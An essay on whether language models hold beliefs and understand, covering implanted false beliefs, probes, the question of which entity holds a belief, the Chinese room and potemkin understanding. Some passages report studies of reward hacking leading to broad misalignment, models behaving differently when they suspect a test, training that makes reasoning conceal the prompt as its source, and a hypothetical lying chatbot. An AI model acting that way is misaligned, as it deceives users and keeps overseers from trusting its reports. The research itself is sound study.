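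All these experiments change concepts, though, and a belief has a proposition as its content. Beckmann and Queloz describe a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model wrote that it *was* the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz compare the feature to a human concept, but unlike the belief that the bridge is closed, it can't be true or false. The lens has a similar limitation, because it mostly finds single words. If it listed "bridge", "ferry" and "closed", we still wouldn't know whether the model took the bridge or the ferry to be closed.

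### Implanting a false belief

Researchers can separate what is true from what a model takes to be true by teaching it something false. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with 24 false claims. Some were plausible reports of recent events. Others contradicted basic science, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance and not the square. They mostly used Llama 3.3 70B and compared three methods:

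- putting a persuasive description of the claim in the prompt
- editing the parts of the network that store the original fact
- training the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treat the claim as true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

One claim was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F (232°C), rather than the true 350°F (177°C). Slocum and colleagues tested whether models used this claim in tasks that didn't mention it. The tasks were to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. Prompted models and document-trained models both tended to use the false claim, while edited models usually didn't. Editing often changed one consequence of a claim but not the others.

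The two successful methods gave different results when Slocum and colleagues challenged the models. They told a model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense, or they had a second model argue with it for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while document-trained models usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. Longer reasoning also made little difference. One model wrote that 350°F was the common advice but still chose 450°F.

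We would expect this if the prompted models had accepted the claim for the conversation and the document-trained models had come to believe it. But training was less effective at instilling the most implausible claims. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, yet identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The model may have accepted the law only for problem-solving, or it may have had two conflicting beliefs that guided different tasks, like Stalnaker's divided minds.

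Slocum and colleagues also looked inside the models by training ordinary truth probes on general knowledge and applying them to the implanted claims. Except for the most implausible claims, the probes mostly labelled the new claim true and the original fact false. This happened in the prompted models as well, even though those models gave up the claim easily. The probes therefore detected something that belief and mere acceptance may share.

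A stricter test used a smaller model with 20 false and 20 true implanted claims. The researchers trained a new probe to separate true from false on 59 topics and tested it on the one they had left out. It identified most of the implanted falsehoods but missed all the claims about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five plausible claims about earlier events. Even where the probe succeeded, the model may not have disbelieved the claim. The invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected that difference.

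In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (November 2026) tried to instill false claims through a line in the prompt as deeply as training on documents does. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on documents about thousands of false claims, with a marked statement of the claim before each document. They then gave it marked claims it had never seen, such as that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. On simple questions, the share of answers that followed the claim without citing the prompt rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000.

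That standard is partly too strict as a test of belief, because the driver can believe that the bridge is closed and still say that she got it from the sign. Sutradhar and Roger wanted the model to treat the claim as its own knowledge, so they counted "the provided facts say" as a failure. Their other results are more informative. The trained model used the claims to fix code and make estimates, but it abandoned the claims under pressure more often than models trained on documents about a single claim did.

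They also used the Jacobian lens to look for words like "false" and "mistaken" while the models processed answers based on the claims. In the original model, these words were much more active for a false claim than when the prompt contained no claim. In the trained model, they were about as weak for false claims as for true ones. This is some evidence that the trained model wasn't privately rejecting what it wrote, though it could reject a claim in a form the lens doesn't detect. For claims about the model's own situation, such as whether it is being tested, Sutradhar and Roger measured only behaviour, and they don't say that the model believed those claims.

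Training can lead a model to express an attitude without the attitude having the effects its designers expected. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained models on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in a task instead of doing the task properly. Models that learn to do it can start behaving badly in unrelated ways, but telling them during that training that it is acceptable prevents this. Their models spoke favourably of reward hacking, yet still became broadly misaligned after learning to do it. A sincere belief might not have protected them either, since people who think a little cheating is fine may also go on to worse things. But while the documents changed what the models said about cheating, they clearly didn't replace the old association between cheating and other bad conduct.

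### Premises written in English

In agents like those in Smallville, the candidate premises are sentences in a memory file, so an investigator can read them directly. Such a sentence easily meets some of the conditions on belief, because its content is plain and anyone can check whether it is consistent with the rest of the file. But the agent may not use the sentence, either because the program doesn't retrieve it or because it doesn't affect the model's output.

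We could test this by editing the file. Suppose an agent has recorded that the Valentine's party starts at five, and someone changes this to six. If the agent then leaves home later, tells a neighbour "six" and fits in another errand first, the sentence was working as a premise. If only its answer to "When is the party?" changes, the sentence is more like a line the agent can recite. The edit is easier to interpret than a change in activations because we know which proposition it alters.

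Researchers can run the same test on written reasoning, and some of that reasoning clearly affects what models do. When Anthropic started its research model's reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, the model backed off every time. But a model can write down reasons that had little to do with its answer. Friedman and Duede cite a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and colleagues as evidence that models' reports of what they are doing are often misleading. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a model that interviews job applicants might reject someone because of her race and write a justification that mentions only her experience.

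After the document training, Sutradhar and Roger's model still sometimes wrote that it was following the facts in the prompt. So they rewarded it for acting on the claim without mentioning the prompt anywhere, including in its reasoning. It became less likely to cite the prompt, even on kinds of questions that this training hadn't used. The prompt still determined whether the model followed the claim, because the researchers had designed the method so that the model would follow a false claim only when the prompt contained it. But someone reading the reasoning could conclude that the model had known the claim all along. Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that the reward may have taught the model to stop mentioning the prompt without making it believe anything more firmly.

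Models can also reason without writing out the steps, so an investigator who reads only their text can miss them. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about an old painting. As it copied the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". In another test, Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing out any steps, and 21, 42 and 49 came to the top of the lens's output in that order.

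The faithfulness of written reasoning therefore matters more for deciding which premises to attribute to a model than for deciding whether it has any. If changing a written sentence changes the answer, the model was using that sentence, though perhaps along with premises it didn't write. If the answer stays the same, the sentence may be a justification added afterwards, or the model may have had a second route to the same conclusion, as it did with Dallas. Slocum and colleagues found that models which took a position early in their reasoning rarely reversed it. This suggests that much of their later reasoning defended the position and did little to decide it.

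### Whether internal findings need behaviour

In 2025, the philosopher David Chalmers proposed explaining AI systems in terms of attitudes such as belief and desire, an approach he called propositional interpretability. It is attractive because such explanations already work for people. According to Friedman and Duede, researchers usually pursue this aim by finding an internal state, comparing what it does with a list of what beliefs do, and calling it a belief if the two match.

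Friedman and Duede mainly object that this exercise can't distinguish belief from acceptance in Bratman's sense. A state that a model merely accepts could also affect its answers, apply across subjects and be fairly coherent, and so satisfy Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions. To tell the two apart, we have to vary the context and the stakes and see what changes, and training a probe on true and false sentences doesn't do this.

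They support the objection with an example from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish find objects in the dark by producing an electric field, and they adjust it when another fish's field interferes. Researchers first mapped this response by applying signals to the whole fish. They realised only after watching fish hunt that broad signals come mainly from other fish and narrow ones from prey. When they applied narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism they had missed. By analogy, researchers who don't know what a model's states do in ordinary use may test them in the wrong way.

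Friedman and Duede prefer to start with behaviour in many settings, which they think can answer practical questions without attributing beliefs. They cite a 2025 study in which Geng and colleagues asked models about topics such as banning single-use plastics and gave them a related choice, such as which cutlery to use. After the models had debated the topic or read about it, both their stated views and their choices shifted. Anyone deploying such a model should know about these shifts, whether or not the views were beliefs. But the study's two measures don't settle whether the model had changed its mind or was going along with the last person it talked to. A company might also want to know that, because it affects what the model will do for the next person.

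The objection is right about probes, and Slocum and colleagues' prompted models are a real example. On an ordinary probe, their activations looked like a believer's, and only a challenge showed how weak their commitment was. The objection applies less well to experiments that change a model's activations, because these measure behaviour. For example, the swap from France to China would have shown little if nobody had asked the model about capitals and languages.

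Internal evidence can help when behaviour misleads. In some safety tests, Gurnee and colleagues found words like "fake" and "fictional" in the lens although the model hadn't written that it suspected a test. Suppressing them sometimes brought out bad behaviour that the model hadn't otherwise shown, so someone who relied on its behaviour alone would have judged it too favourably. Similarly, after Sutradhar and Roger trained a model to do well on a behavioural measure of belief, that measure became weaker evidence of belief, which gave them a reason to look inside the model. Friedman and Duede don't object to such work, but they deny that it can give the full account, or even most of it.

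Researchers could combine the two approaches by repeating the drill driver's situation with an AI agent. In one version, a traffic service tells the agent that the bridge is closed. In the other, the user asks the agent to plan, as an exercise, as if the bridge were closed. Suppose researchers find the state that leads the agent to book the tunnel in each version, and change it from "closed" to "open". If the agent believes the traffic service, the change should affect its booking, its advice to a cyclist and its forecast for the bakery. In the exercise, the change should affect the booking but not the advice to a real cyclist, who could have used the bridge all along.

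## Model, conversation or character: what holds the belief

Two people ask the same language model for the quickest way to town. One has pasted in a council notice saying that the bridge is closed, and the model tells her so and recommends the tunnel. The other has pasted in a message from a friend who has just driven across, and the model tells him that the bridge is open. A driver who said both things would be contradicting herself, but two drivers who said one each would only be disagreeing, and both might be reasoning well from their evidence. So the model's two answers amount to self-contradiction only if the same believer holds both beliefs.

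The belief could belong to the model, the conversation or the character. The trained weights are the same in both conversations, but each conversation has its own text and involves a separate instance. In both, the model also plays a character, the helpful assistant, and it could play others. Philosophers call choosing between these candidates the individuation problem. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) point out in *Where is the Mind?* that even someone who regards a model's beliefs as a useful fiction has to solve it.

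### A simulator and its characters

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, deny that the model has beliefs. They write mainly about base models, which have had only pretraining. A hidden passage before the conversation introduces a helpful assistant, and the model continues the text as that character would. They call the model, together with the program that samples from it, a simulator, and hold that the simulator has no beliefs, though its characters can seem to have them. Suppose a model's training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, and it says that the champions are France, who won in 2018. On their account, the model is playing a truthful person whose knowledge stops in 2018, and does not itself believe that France are the champions.

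Unlike an actor, who usually knows her part before the play begins, a model doesn't commit to a part in advance. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A person picks an object and sticks to it, but the model only gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user asks what the object was and then regenerates the reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, which shows that it hadn't picked one.

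Regenerating replies also helps to distinguish kinds of false statement. If the replies vary widely, the model is making things up, but if they hardly vary, it may be playing someone who sincerely believes the statement. An interpretationist could accept this test and drop the word "playing", because interpretationists count stable answers that help to predict other answers as evidence of belief.

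The account fits current systems less well. Shanahan and colleagues say that the distinction between simulator and character may start to break down after further training, and that a model could stick to one object by recording it in hidden text, which reasoning models can now do. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan writes that the word "belief" needs less caution as systems gain capabilities. For example, a robot with a camera can check whether a pot is full of water, which a simple chatbot can't do.

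### Conversations as believers

Chalmers (2025), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs", terms that leave open whether the beliefs are genuine. He ties the quasi-agent to the conversation. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he rejects the model partly because it doesn't change during a conversation, so it can't learn from the council's notice. He also rejects the hardware, because a computer in New York may process one message and a computer in Texas the next, while a single chip can handle many conversations at once. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* reports his comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, which also runs on machines around the world.

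Goldstein and Lederman reach a similar view from interpretationism in *What does ChatGPT want?* (2025). They look for entities whose behaviour we can predict by attributing a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system too finely. They think the model as a whole fails this test and its instances pass. In their account, an instance wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and to achieve any goals set in its prompt. Given the council's notice, we can predict that the first instance, but not the second, will also warn the user's brother off the bridge if she asks what to tell him.

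The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that only the transcript and the unchanged weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, which he thinks is too little for a lasting believer. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the network also reuses numbers it computed for earlier tokens. In Llama 3 70B, predicting the next token at position 101 draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 connections to earlier computations, each carrying 128 numbers. These connections can carry a plan that isn't yet in the text. In one experiment, Claude had to write a line rhyming with "grab it", and a feature for "rabbit" was active before Claude wrote the line's first words, "His hunger".

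The reply shows that the next step depends on more than the visible text. But if the same model rereads the transcript on another computer, it recreates almost exactly the same internal numbers, so they add little that the weights and the text don't already determine.

They matter more when a company switches models halfway through a conversation. The new model can read the words "His hunger" but can't use the old model's numbers, so it might end the line with "habit" instead. Chalmers thinks the quasi-agent survives the switch because the new model takes over the conversation. He calls the continuing entity a thread. Beckmann and Butlin think a new mind replaces the old one. The dispute makes little practical difference in the bridge case, since the new model can read the council's notice too. It would lose only what the old model had concluded but not written down.

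### Characters as believers

A conversation can also contain more than one character. Beckmann and Butlin define a persona as a stable set of dispositions that we can recognise again and interpret as a character with fairly coherent beliefs and values. They cite a 2026 study in which Lu and colleagues had three models play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. In Gemma 2 27B, four directions accounted for 70 per cent of the variation between the roles. In all three models, the main direction ran from roles resembling the helpful assistant to more fantastical ones. As one conversation led a model to talk about its own consciousness, the model's activations moved steadily away from the assistant end of this direction.

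Beckmann and Butlin then edited the activations that Qwen 3 32B had stored from its own earlier replies in such a conversation, shifting them towards the assistant. When asked ten times who it was, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", while the edited model always called itself a language model. The experiment was small, but it suggests that a model keeps up a character partly by drawing on its stored activations.

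They take two new views seriously. On the instance-persona view, a new mind begins when the persona changes within a conversation. On the model-persona view, the mind is the set of mechanisms in the model that produces a given persona, so the same mind can be active in thousands of conversations. On this view, someone who lost a conversation with a character and got the same model to produce that character again would have found the same individual.

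The candidates give different answers in three situations:

| Believer | Two conversations assert opposite things | The persona changes midway | The model changes midway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | One believer contradicts itself | Same believer | New believer |
| Instance | Two believers disagree | Same believer | New believer |
| Thread | Two believers disagree | Same believer | Same believer |
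| Instance-persona | Two believers disagree | New believer | New believer |
| Model-persona | One believer holds both, if the persona is the same | New believer | New believer |

The instance-persona view fits ordinary beliefs poorly. If the assistant turns into a ghost after reading the council's notice, the ghost can still use the notice to recommend the tunnel. Beckmann and Butlin count this as a real problem for the view, because the ghost is supposed to be a new mind but starts out connected to the old one's beliefs. They compare the case to Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character changed after an iron rod went through his brain. Gage kept his memories, and most people would say he was still the same person.

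On the model-persona view, one mind can believe both that the bridge is closed and that it is open. Beckmann and Butlin think this is no stranger than a person believing different things at different times, because different experiences explain the two beliefs. But a person's later belief usually replaces the earlier one, whereas these two are held at the same time and don't affect each other. To predict which route the model will recommend, we need to know which conversation it is in. So even if the mind is the persona, we still have to assign the belief about the bridge to a conversation.

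Personas have a better claim to beliefs of their own where a change of character also changes what the model treats as true. Beckmann and Butlin cite a 2026 study by Lampinen and colleagues as evidence that a direction separating true from false claims can depend on the persona. However, a study by Sturgeon and colleagues from the same year found that playing a historical figure such as Darwin left a model's representations of truth largely intact, while training that made a model broadly malicious changed them more. This suggests that playing Darwin is closer to pretence, but that a deeper persona, such as one produced by training, might have its own beliefs. Still, a probe's readings may change with the persona only because the model has started to represent truth in a way the probe can't detect.

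### Splitting one conversation into many

Smolin and Wilder tested how far degrees of belief differ between instances of the same model. They used Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, with 30 cases from each of their three domains. For each case, they did the following:

1. They asked the model to reason about how likely the unknown was, for example whether a patient had kidney disease. They didn't ask for a number. They sampled five separate lines of reasoning.
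2. After each line of reasoning, they asked for a probability five times, with each answer independent of the others.

This gave 30 × 5 × 5 = 750 answers per model in each domain. The line of reasoning typically accounted for about half of the variation in the answers about a case, so answers that followed the same line were more alike than answers that followed different ones.

A smaller example shows what "half" means. Suppose two answers given after one line of reasoning are 10 and 30 per cent, and two given after another are 30 and 50 per cent. The overall average is 30, and the average squared distance from it is (400 + 0 + 0 + 400)/4 = 200. Now replace each answer with the average for its line of reasoning, giving 20, 20, 40 and 40. The average squared distance falls to 100, so the line of reasoning accounts for half of the variation.

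The instances all had the same patient details and reached different estimates because they had reasoned differently, as two doctors might after reading the same notes. This is a good reason to attribute the resulting degree of belief to the instance. But the estimate wasn't completely settled, because the other half of the variation arose after the shared reasoning had ended.

The figure of one half also leaves out differences between cases. If every instance thinks kidney disease is far more likely in a diabetic 75-year-old than in a healthy 25-year-old, that judgement comes from what the instances share. In a second experiment, Smolin and Wilder sampled 20 lines of reasoning per case and followed each with all 16 of their usual prompts. As before, they used some of the answers to predict the others. Predictions were generally better, sometimes much better, when both sets of answers followed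 the same line of reasoning. But answers that followed a different line usually still had some predictive value, so instances of one model tend to have similar beliefs.

In Smolin and Wilder's main results, the 16 answers about a patient came from 16 separate prompts, and so from 16 instances. If instances are the believers, the hidden number that predicted those answers described a tendency all 16 shared, rather than any one believer's degree of belief.

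The best candidate for what holds a belief may therefore depend on the belief. Nearly every instance of a current model relies on the fact that Paris is the capital of France, so we lose little by attributing that belief to the model. But the belief that the bridge is closed belongs to the instance that read the notice.

### Two replies to the charge of instability

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the claim that models have beliefs and desires. A small change in a question can change a model's behaviour so much that it is hard to see the model as pursuing any one goal.

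Their reply that each session is a separate agent deals with the two conversations about the bridge, and the branching experiment supports it to some extent, but it doesn't explain instability within a single conversation. Claude Mythos 5's answers about whether it might be affecting real systems changed repeatedly over one transcript, at one point only because Anthropic had shortened the earlier text. We could say that a single agent kept changing its mind, but shortening the text gave it no new evidence about whether it was affecting real systems.

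The reply also creates a difficulty for investigators, because it implies that Anthropic was consulting other agents when it asked separate instances of Mythos 5 which outputs came from real systems. Their answers show what the model could recognise, but not what the instance in the incident believed.

Goldstein and Levinstein also replied that the model lies in pursuit of a stable goal, such as pleasing the user. The branching experiment counts against this as a general explanation. All five lines of reasoning about a patient began with the same prompt, so the user's apparent wishes were the same, but the answers differed.

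Lying may still explain other cases, and it should leave a recognisable pattern. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a chatbot playing a dishonest car dealer. One buyer knows only the car's mileage, and another knows only its age. To deceive both, the dealer must lie to the first about the age and to the second about the mileage. An investigator who posed as each buyer would see that the false answers depended on what the buyer could check. Answers that were merely unstable wouldn't follow this pattern. Similarly, if an agent told an impatient user that the bridge was open but booked the tunnel for him, its action would suggest that it had a steady belief and had lied about it.

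### How finely to divide

Treating each session as a separate agent removes contradictions between sessions. We could go further and count a new agent whenever the persona changes, or even with every answer, but with a new agent for every answer, anything would look coherent. Suppose a toy answers "yes" or "no" at random, and we ask it ten times whether the bridge is closed. It says yes six times and no four times. If we credit each answer to a different believer, we get ten believers who never contradict themselves, but we have learned nothing that helps us predict the toy's eleventh answer.

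Goldstein and Lederman's condition against dividing the system too finely is meant to rule out a separate believer for each answer. One way to apply it is to require that some of a believer's behaviour helps us predict the rest. A believer that existed for only one answer would fail this test because it would have no other behaviour to predict. An instance that has read the council's notice can pass, since it can recommend the tunnel, warn a cyclist and expect the bakery to be quiet, and its first answer helps us predict the others.

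The boundaries between believers also need a basis other than the contradictions they remove. If a new believer began whenever the model contradicted itself, no behaviour could count as inconsistent. The start of a new conversation provides a separate basis, because the new instance can't use text from the old one. A marked shift in the activations linked to a persona could be another, if researchers can identify it without checking whether the answers conflict.

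A finer division should then predict new behaviour better than a coarser one. Smolin and Wilder tested predictions within and across lines of reasoning, and the finer division did better. Beckmann and Butlin argue that personas would improve on Goldstein and Lederman's account, because a model can drift into talking about its consciousness without being told to. Nobody would predict this from a wish to be helpful, honest and harmless. To show that personas also have different beliefs, researchers would need to find that knowing the persona improves predictions of behaviour that depends on what the model takes to be true, such as which route it books.

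The same problem arises on a smaller scale in people. Stalnaker explained some failures of reasoning by dividing a mind into separate belief states, and one might ask why these don't belong to separate believers. In a person, a well-chosen question can connect them, as when the crossword solver recognises "dreamt". Two conversations with a model normally have no such connection, but a user can create one by pasting the friend's message into the conversation that contains the council's notice. If the message is more recent, that instance should then recommend the bridge. The other instance would have nothing to reconsider, because it never saw the notice.

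## From having beliefs to understanding

Both an instance and a person can read the council's notice and believe that the bridge is closed without understanding why. Suppose the notice says that a bearing has seized, and the driver doesn't know that bearings let a bridge slide a little as it expands in the heat. She believes the explanation, which is true, and she can repeat it to her passenger. But unlike an engineer who read the same notice, she couldn't say whether a hot day makes the problem worse.

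The driver understands the sentence "The bridge is closed". She would understand it even if she thought the sign was a prank, so understanding a sentence doesn't require believing it. Understanding a subject, such as bridge engineering, is broader. It comes in degrees, and someone can understand a subject while holding some false beliefs about it, as Newton did with mechanics. Understanding why something is so concerns a particular fact and what explains it.

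According to Beckmann and Queloz, philosophers widely agree that understanding involves grasping connections. Jonathan Kvanvig, for instance, describes it as grasping the explanatory and conceptual links between pieces of information. To understand the sentence, the driver has to connect a bridge being closed with being unable to cross it. To understand why the bridge is closed, she has to connect the seized bearing with heat and cracking. To understand bridge engineering, she would have to see how a large number of such facts depend on one another.

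### A student who can recite a theorem

One proposal replaces the metaphor of "grasping" a content with a list of abilities. On this view, someone understands a content to the extent that she can use it well, by drawing its consequences, applying it to new cases, explaining it and correcting mistakes about it.

Suppose a student can recite Pythagoras's theorem. If a right-angled triangle has shorter sides *a* and *b* and longest side *c*, then *a*² + *b*² = *c*². His teacher tests him on each ability:

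- *Consequences.* Could a triangle with sides of 5, 6 and 8 have a right angle? It couldn't, because 25 + 36 is 61 and 8² is 64. The student doesn't know how to start.
- *New cases.* A 13-foot ladder leans against a wall, with its foot 5 feet from the wall. The ladder is the longest side, so it reaches √(169 − 25) = 12 feet up. The student adds the squares instead and gets √194, or about 13.9 feet.
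- *Mistakes.* A 13-foot ladder can't reach 13.9 feet up a wall. He doesn't notice.
- *Explanation.* Four copies of the triangle fit inside a square with sides of *a* + *b*, leaving a tilted square with sides of *c* in the middle. So (*a* + *b*)² = 4 × *ab*/2 + *c*², and subtracting 2*ab* from both sides gives the theorem. The student can say only that it's in the book.

He trusts the book, so he may well believe the theorem, but he doesn't understand it. An inferentialist might even say that he believes only that a certain sentence is true.

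The abilities involved in understanding don't always go together. A builder who marks out square corners with a 3-4-5 loop of string can apply the Pythagorean theorem without being able to explain it. As with belief, saying which abilities he has is more informative than arguing over whether he understands.

On this proposal, understanding extends an ability that belief already requires, the ability to draw conclusions. Someone who believes that a bridge is closed has to draw some obvious conclusions from that belief. To understand why it is closed, she has to draw less obvious ones, in situations she hasn't met before. Evidence about how a language model uses its beliefs is therefore also evidence about what it understands.

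In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) distinguishes functional from human-like understanding and recommends describing models by the tasks they perform reliably. The four abilities measure functional understanding. John Searle gave the best-known argument that a system could give all the right responses without understanding anything.

### The Chinese room

In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), Searle imagined himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in slips of paper with Chinese characters on them, and he follows an English rulebook that tells him, by shape alone, which characters to pass back. The rules are so good that his answers read like a native speaker's. His argument has five steps:

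1. Searle could carry out by hand any program that makes a computer answer questions in Chinese.
2. While doing so, he wouldn't understand Chinese.
3. If he doesn't understand Chinese, nothing else in the room does either.
4. So the program could run without anything understanding Chinese.
5. So running the right program isn't enough for understanding.

Searle needs the first step to be true only in principle. A language model with 70 billion weights does roughly 140 billion multiplications and additions for each token, which would take him more than 4,000 years at one per second. The second step seems right too, since he could not answer if someone asked him in English what the slips said.

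The systems reply is an objection to the third step. On this view, Searle is like a computer's processor, and the whole system, including the rulebook and his scratch paper, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do the calculations in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the whole system, he argued, and still wouldn't understand Chinese.

This answer assumes that if anything in Searle's head understood Chinese, Searle would. Suppose someone tells him in Chinese that the bridge is closed. He recommends the tunnel to her in Chinese, but an hour later he drives to the bridge himself, because nothing connects his own beliefs with the symbols he has been working on. Two conversations with the same language model are disconnected in much the same way, which was a reason to credit them with separate beliefs. A man who had memorised such a rulebook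 would be very unusual, so the idea of two believers in his head may be less absurd than it seems.

In the robot reply, the program runs in a robot with cameras and motors, so its symbols have some connection with bridges. The octopus had no such connection with coconuts. Searle answered that the reply concedes his main point, that manipulating symbols isn't enough for understanding. He also imagined himself working inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from a camera, and some that he sends out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this and still understands nothing.

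The concession matters only to people who thought a program could understand without any connection to the world. Harman didn't think this, because his functional roles include perception and action. And even if the man inside the robot knows nothing about the bridge, the robot might know something about it.

A defender of functional role has to reject the claim that nothing in the system understands Chinese unless Searle does in order to resist both of his answers. She can still agree with him that nothing understands Chinese if the rulebook just lists replies, as Block's machine does. But a different rulebook might have Searle keep a record, in symbols he can't read, that changes when someone reports that the bridge has reopened and then affects his answers about buses and the bakery. Searle's conclusion is the same for both rulebooks, because his argument doesn't depend on what the rules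 do.

Searle also pointed out that a computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anyone wet. But a simulation of addition does add. If understanding consists in abilities, it is like addition in this respect. If it also requires experience, as Schwitzgebel thinks full belief does, it may be more like a storm, and a test of abilities couldn't settle whether a system has it.

### Tiers of understanding inside a model

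If it matters what the rules do, researchers need to find out which ones a trained model has learned. Beckmann and Queloz sort the findings into three tiers of understanding, each of which needs a different internal organisation:

| Tier | What the model connects | Internal organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different presentations of one thing, such as a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge and the words "San Francisco's most famous landmark" | A feature, which is a direction in the activations that responds to all of them and affects what the model writes |
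| State-of-the-world | Things and the facts about them, such as the bridge and its location, or an Othello board as it changes | Learned links between features, or a record that the model updates as it reads |
| Principled | Many facts that fall under one rule, such as the sums in modular addition | A circuit, which is a group of components that work out answers, including to new cases |

A learned link between features could be little more than recitation, like the student's link from "Pythagoras" to "*a*² + *b*² = *c*²". The Othello network's record of the board is better evidence of understanding, because the network uses it to work out legal moves in positions it has never seen.

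Beckmann and Queloz argue that the modular addition circuit meets philosophers' main conditions for explanatory understanding. It relies on true geometric facts, brings many sums under one principle and handles new sums. But the network can't explain its method or find the error in someone else's sum, so by the standard of the four abilities it understands less than a good student.

Beckmann and Queloz also describe a large difference between models and people. A model develops many mechanisms of very uneven quality and runs them side by side, a pattern they call a "motley mix". When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates the answer at about 92 while others work out its last digits, and together they produce 95. People use shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz think people can notice when a shortcut is unreliable and override it. They also think people try to explain as much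 as possible with a few principles, while models are under much less pressure to do so.

A good mechanism can therefore have less influence on a model's output than worse ones. In one case, researchers found a circuit that correctly processed the logical form of simple arguments. The models were still less likely to accept a valid argument when its premises were absurd, for example when one classed apples as institutions, because mechanisms that responded to the subject matter outweighed the circuit. People make the same kind of mistake, so this example alone doesn't show a difference in kind between people and models. But finding a good circuit isn't enough to establish that a model understands logic, since the circuit may not determine what the model says.

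Nor is a high score enough, because a model might get it from a few sound principles or from a large collection of shortcuts.

### Defining a concept and misapplying it

Students misunderstand Pythagoras's theorem in only a few common ways, so a teacher can find most misunderstandings with a few good questions, without asking about every possible triangle. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that tests designed for people are unreliable for models because they rely on this pattern in human mistakes.

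They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function that labels every example correct or incorrect. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions that a person can answer correctly only if their whole interpretation is correct. Suppose people interpret "haiku" in one of three ways: as a poem with lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables (the correct one here), as a poem with lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, or as any poem with three lines. A single question, whether a particular 5-8-5 poem is a haiku, is then a keystone, because only people with the correct interpretation will say no.

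But a model might label every poem correctly except poems about trains, and so pass the test with the wrong concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend. The train rule resembles quaddition. Kripke's sceptic needed only the possibility of such a rule, but Mancoridis and colleagues set out to measure how often models' errors depart from the human pattern.

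They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2 per cent of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues then tested whether each model could use the concepts it had defined correctly:

- When models had to say whether something was an example of the concept, the failure score was 0.55. This score is twice the error rate, so that guessing scores 1, which means that about 27 per cent of the answers were wrong.
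- When they had to produce an example that met certain constraints, they failed 40 per cent of the time.
- When they had to edit something so that it became an example, or stopped being one, they also failed 40 per cent of the time.

GPT-4o, for instance, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, failed to follow it in a poem, and then recognised that its words didn't rhyme.

In another test, models produced examples and non-examples of a concept, then judged them in a separate query. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.03 and 0.04. But o3-mini's consistency evidently didn't carry over to grading its own answers to questions it had written, where about a third of its grades were wrong.

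These results show that a correct definition was weak evidence that these models could use a concept. It is less clear that people differ. The student who recites Pythagoras's theorem can also state something he can't use, so a definition isn't a keystone for people either. Mancoridis and colleagues acknowledge this problem and tried requiring some correct classifications as well as a definition, which improved later performance only modestly. However, they then counted a model as understanding a concept only if it answered ten more questions correctly. A model that got each question right 90 per cent of the time would do that in only about 35 per cent of attempts (0.9^10).

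Mancoridis and colleagues also didn't give the tasks to people for comparison. They judged from examples that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes. And a model that fails with haiku may just be bad at counting syllables, as models have been at counting the letters in "strawberry".

The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates don't show how often current models misapply concepts. But the argument about keystones doesn't depend on the rates. Anyone who infers understanding from a model's exam results still needs a reason to think the exam detects the model's misunderstandings as well as it detects people's.

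### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The models in that experiment explained concepts better than they used them. A proof released in November 2026 has the opposite problem, with an enormous amount of correct reasoning and very little explanation.

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude and published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Several independently written programs had checked it, and two tools had confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis.

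Like Searle in his room, those checking programs apply formal rules to symbols, and few people would say that they understand prime numbers. So going through a long chain of valid inferences doesn't by itself require understanding. Finding the chain is much harder, because something has to pick out the promising moves. If there were ten permitted moves at each of 100 steps and only one sequence worked, there would be 10^100 sequences to try.

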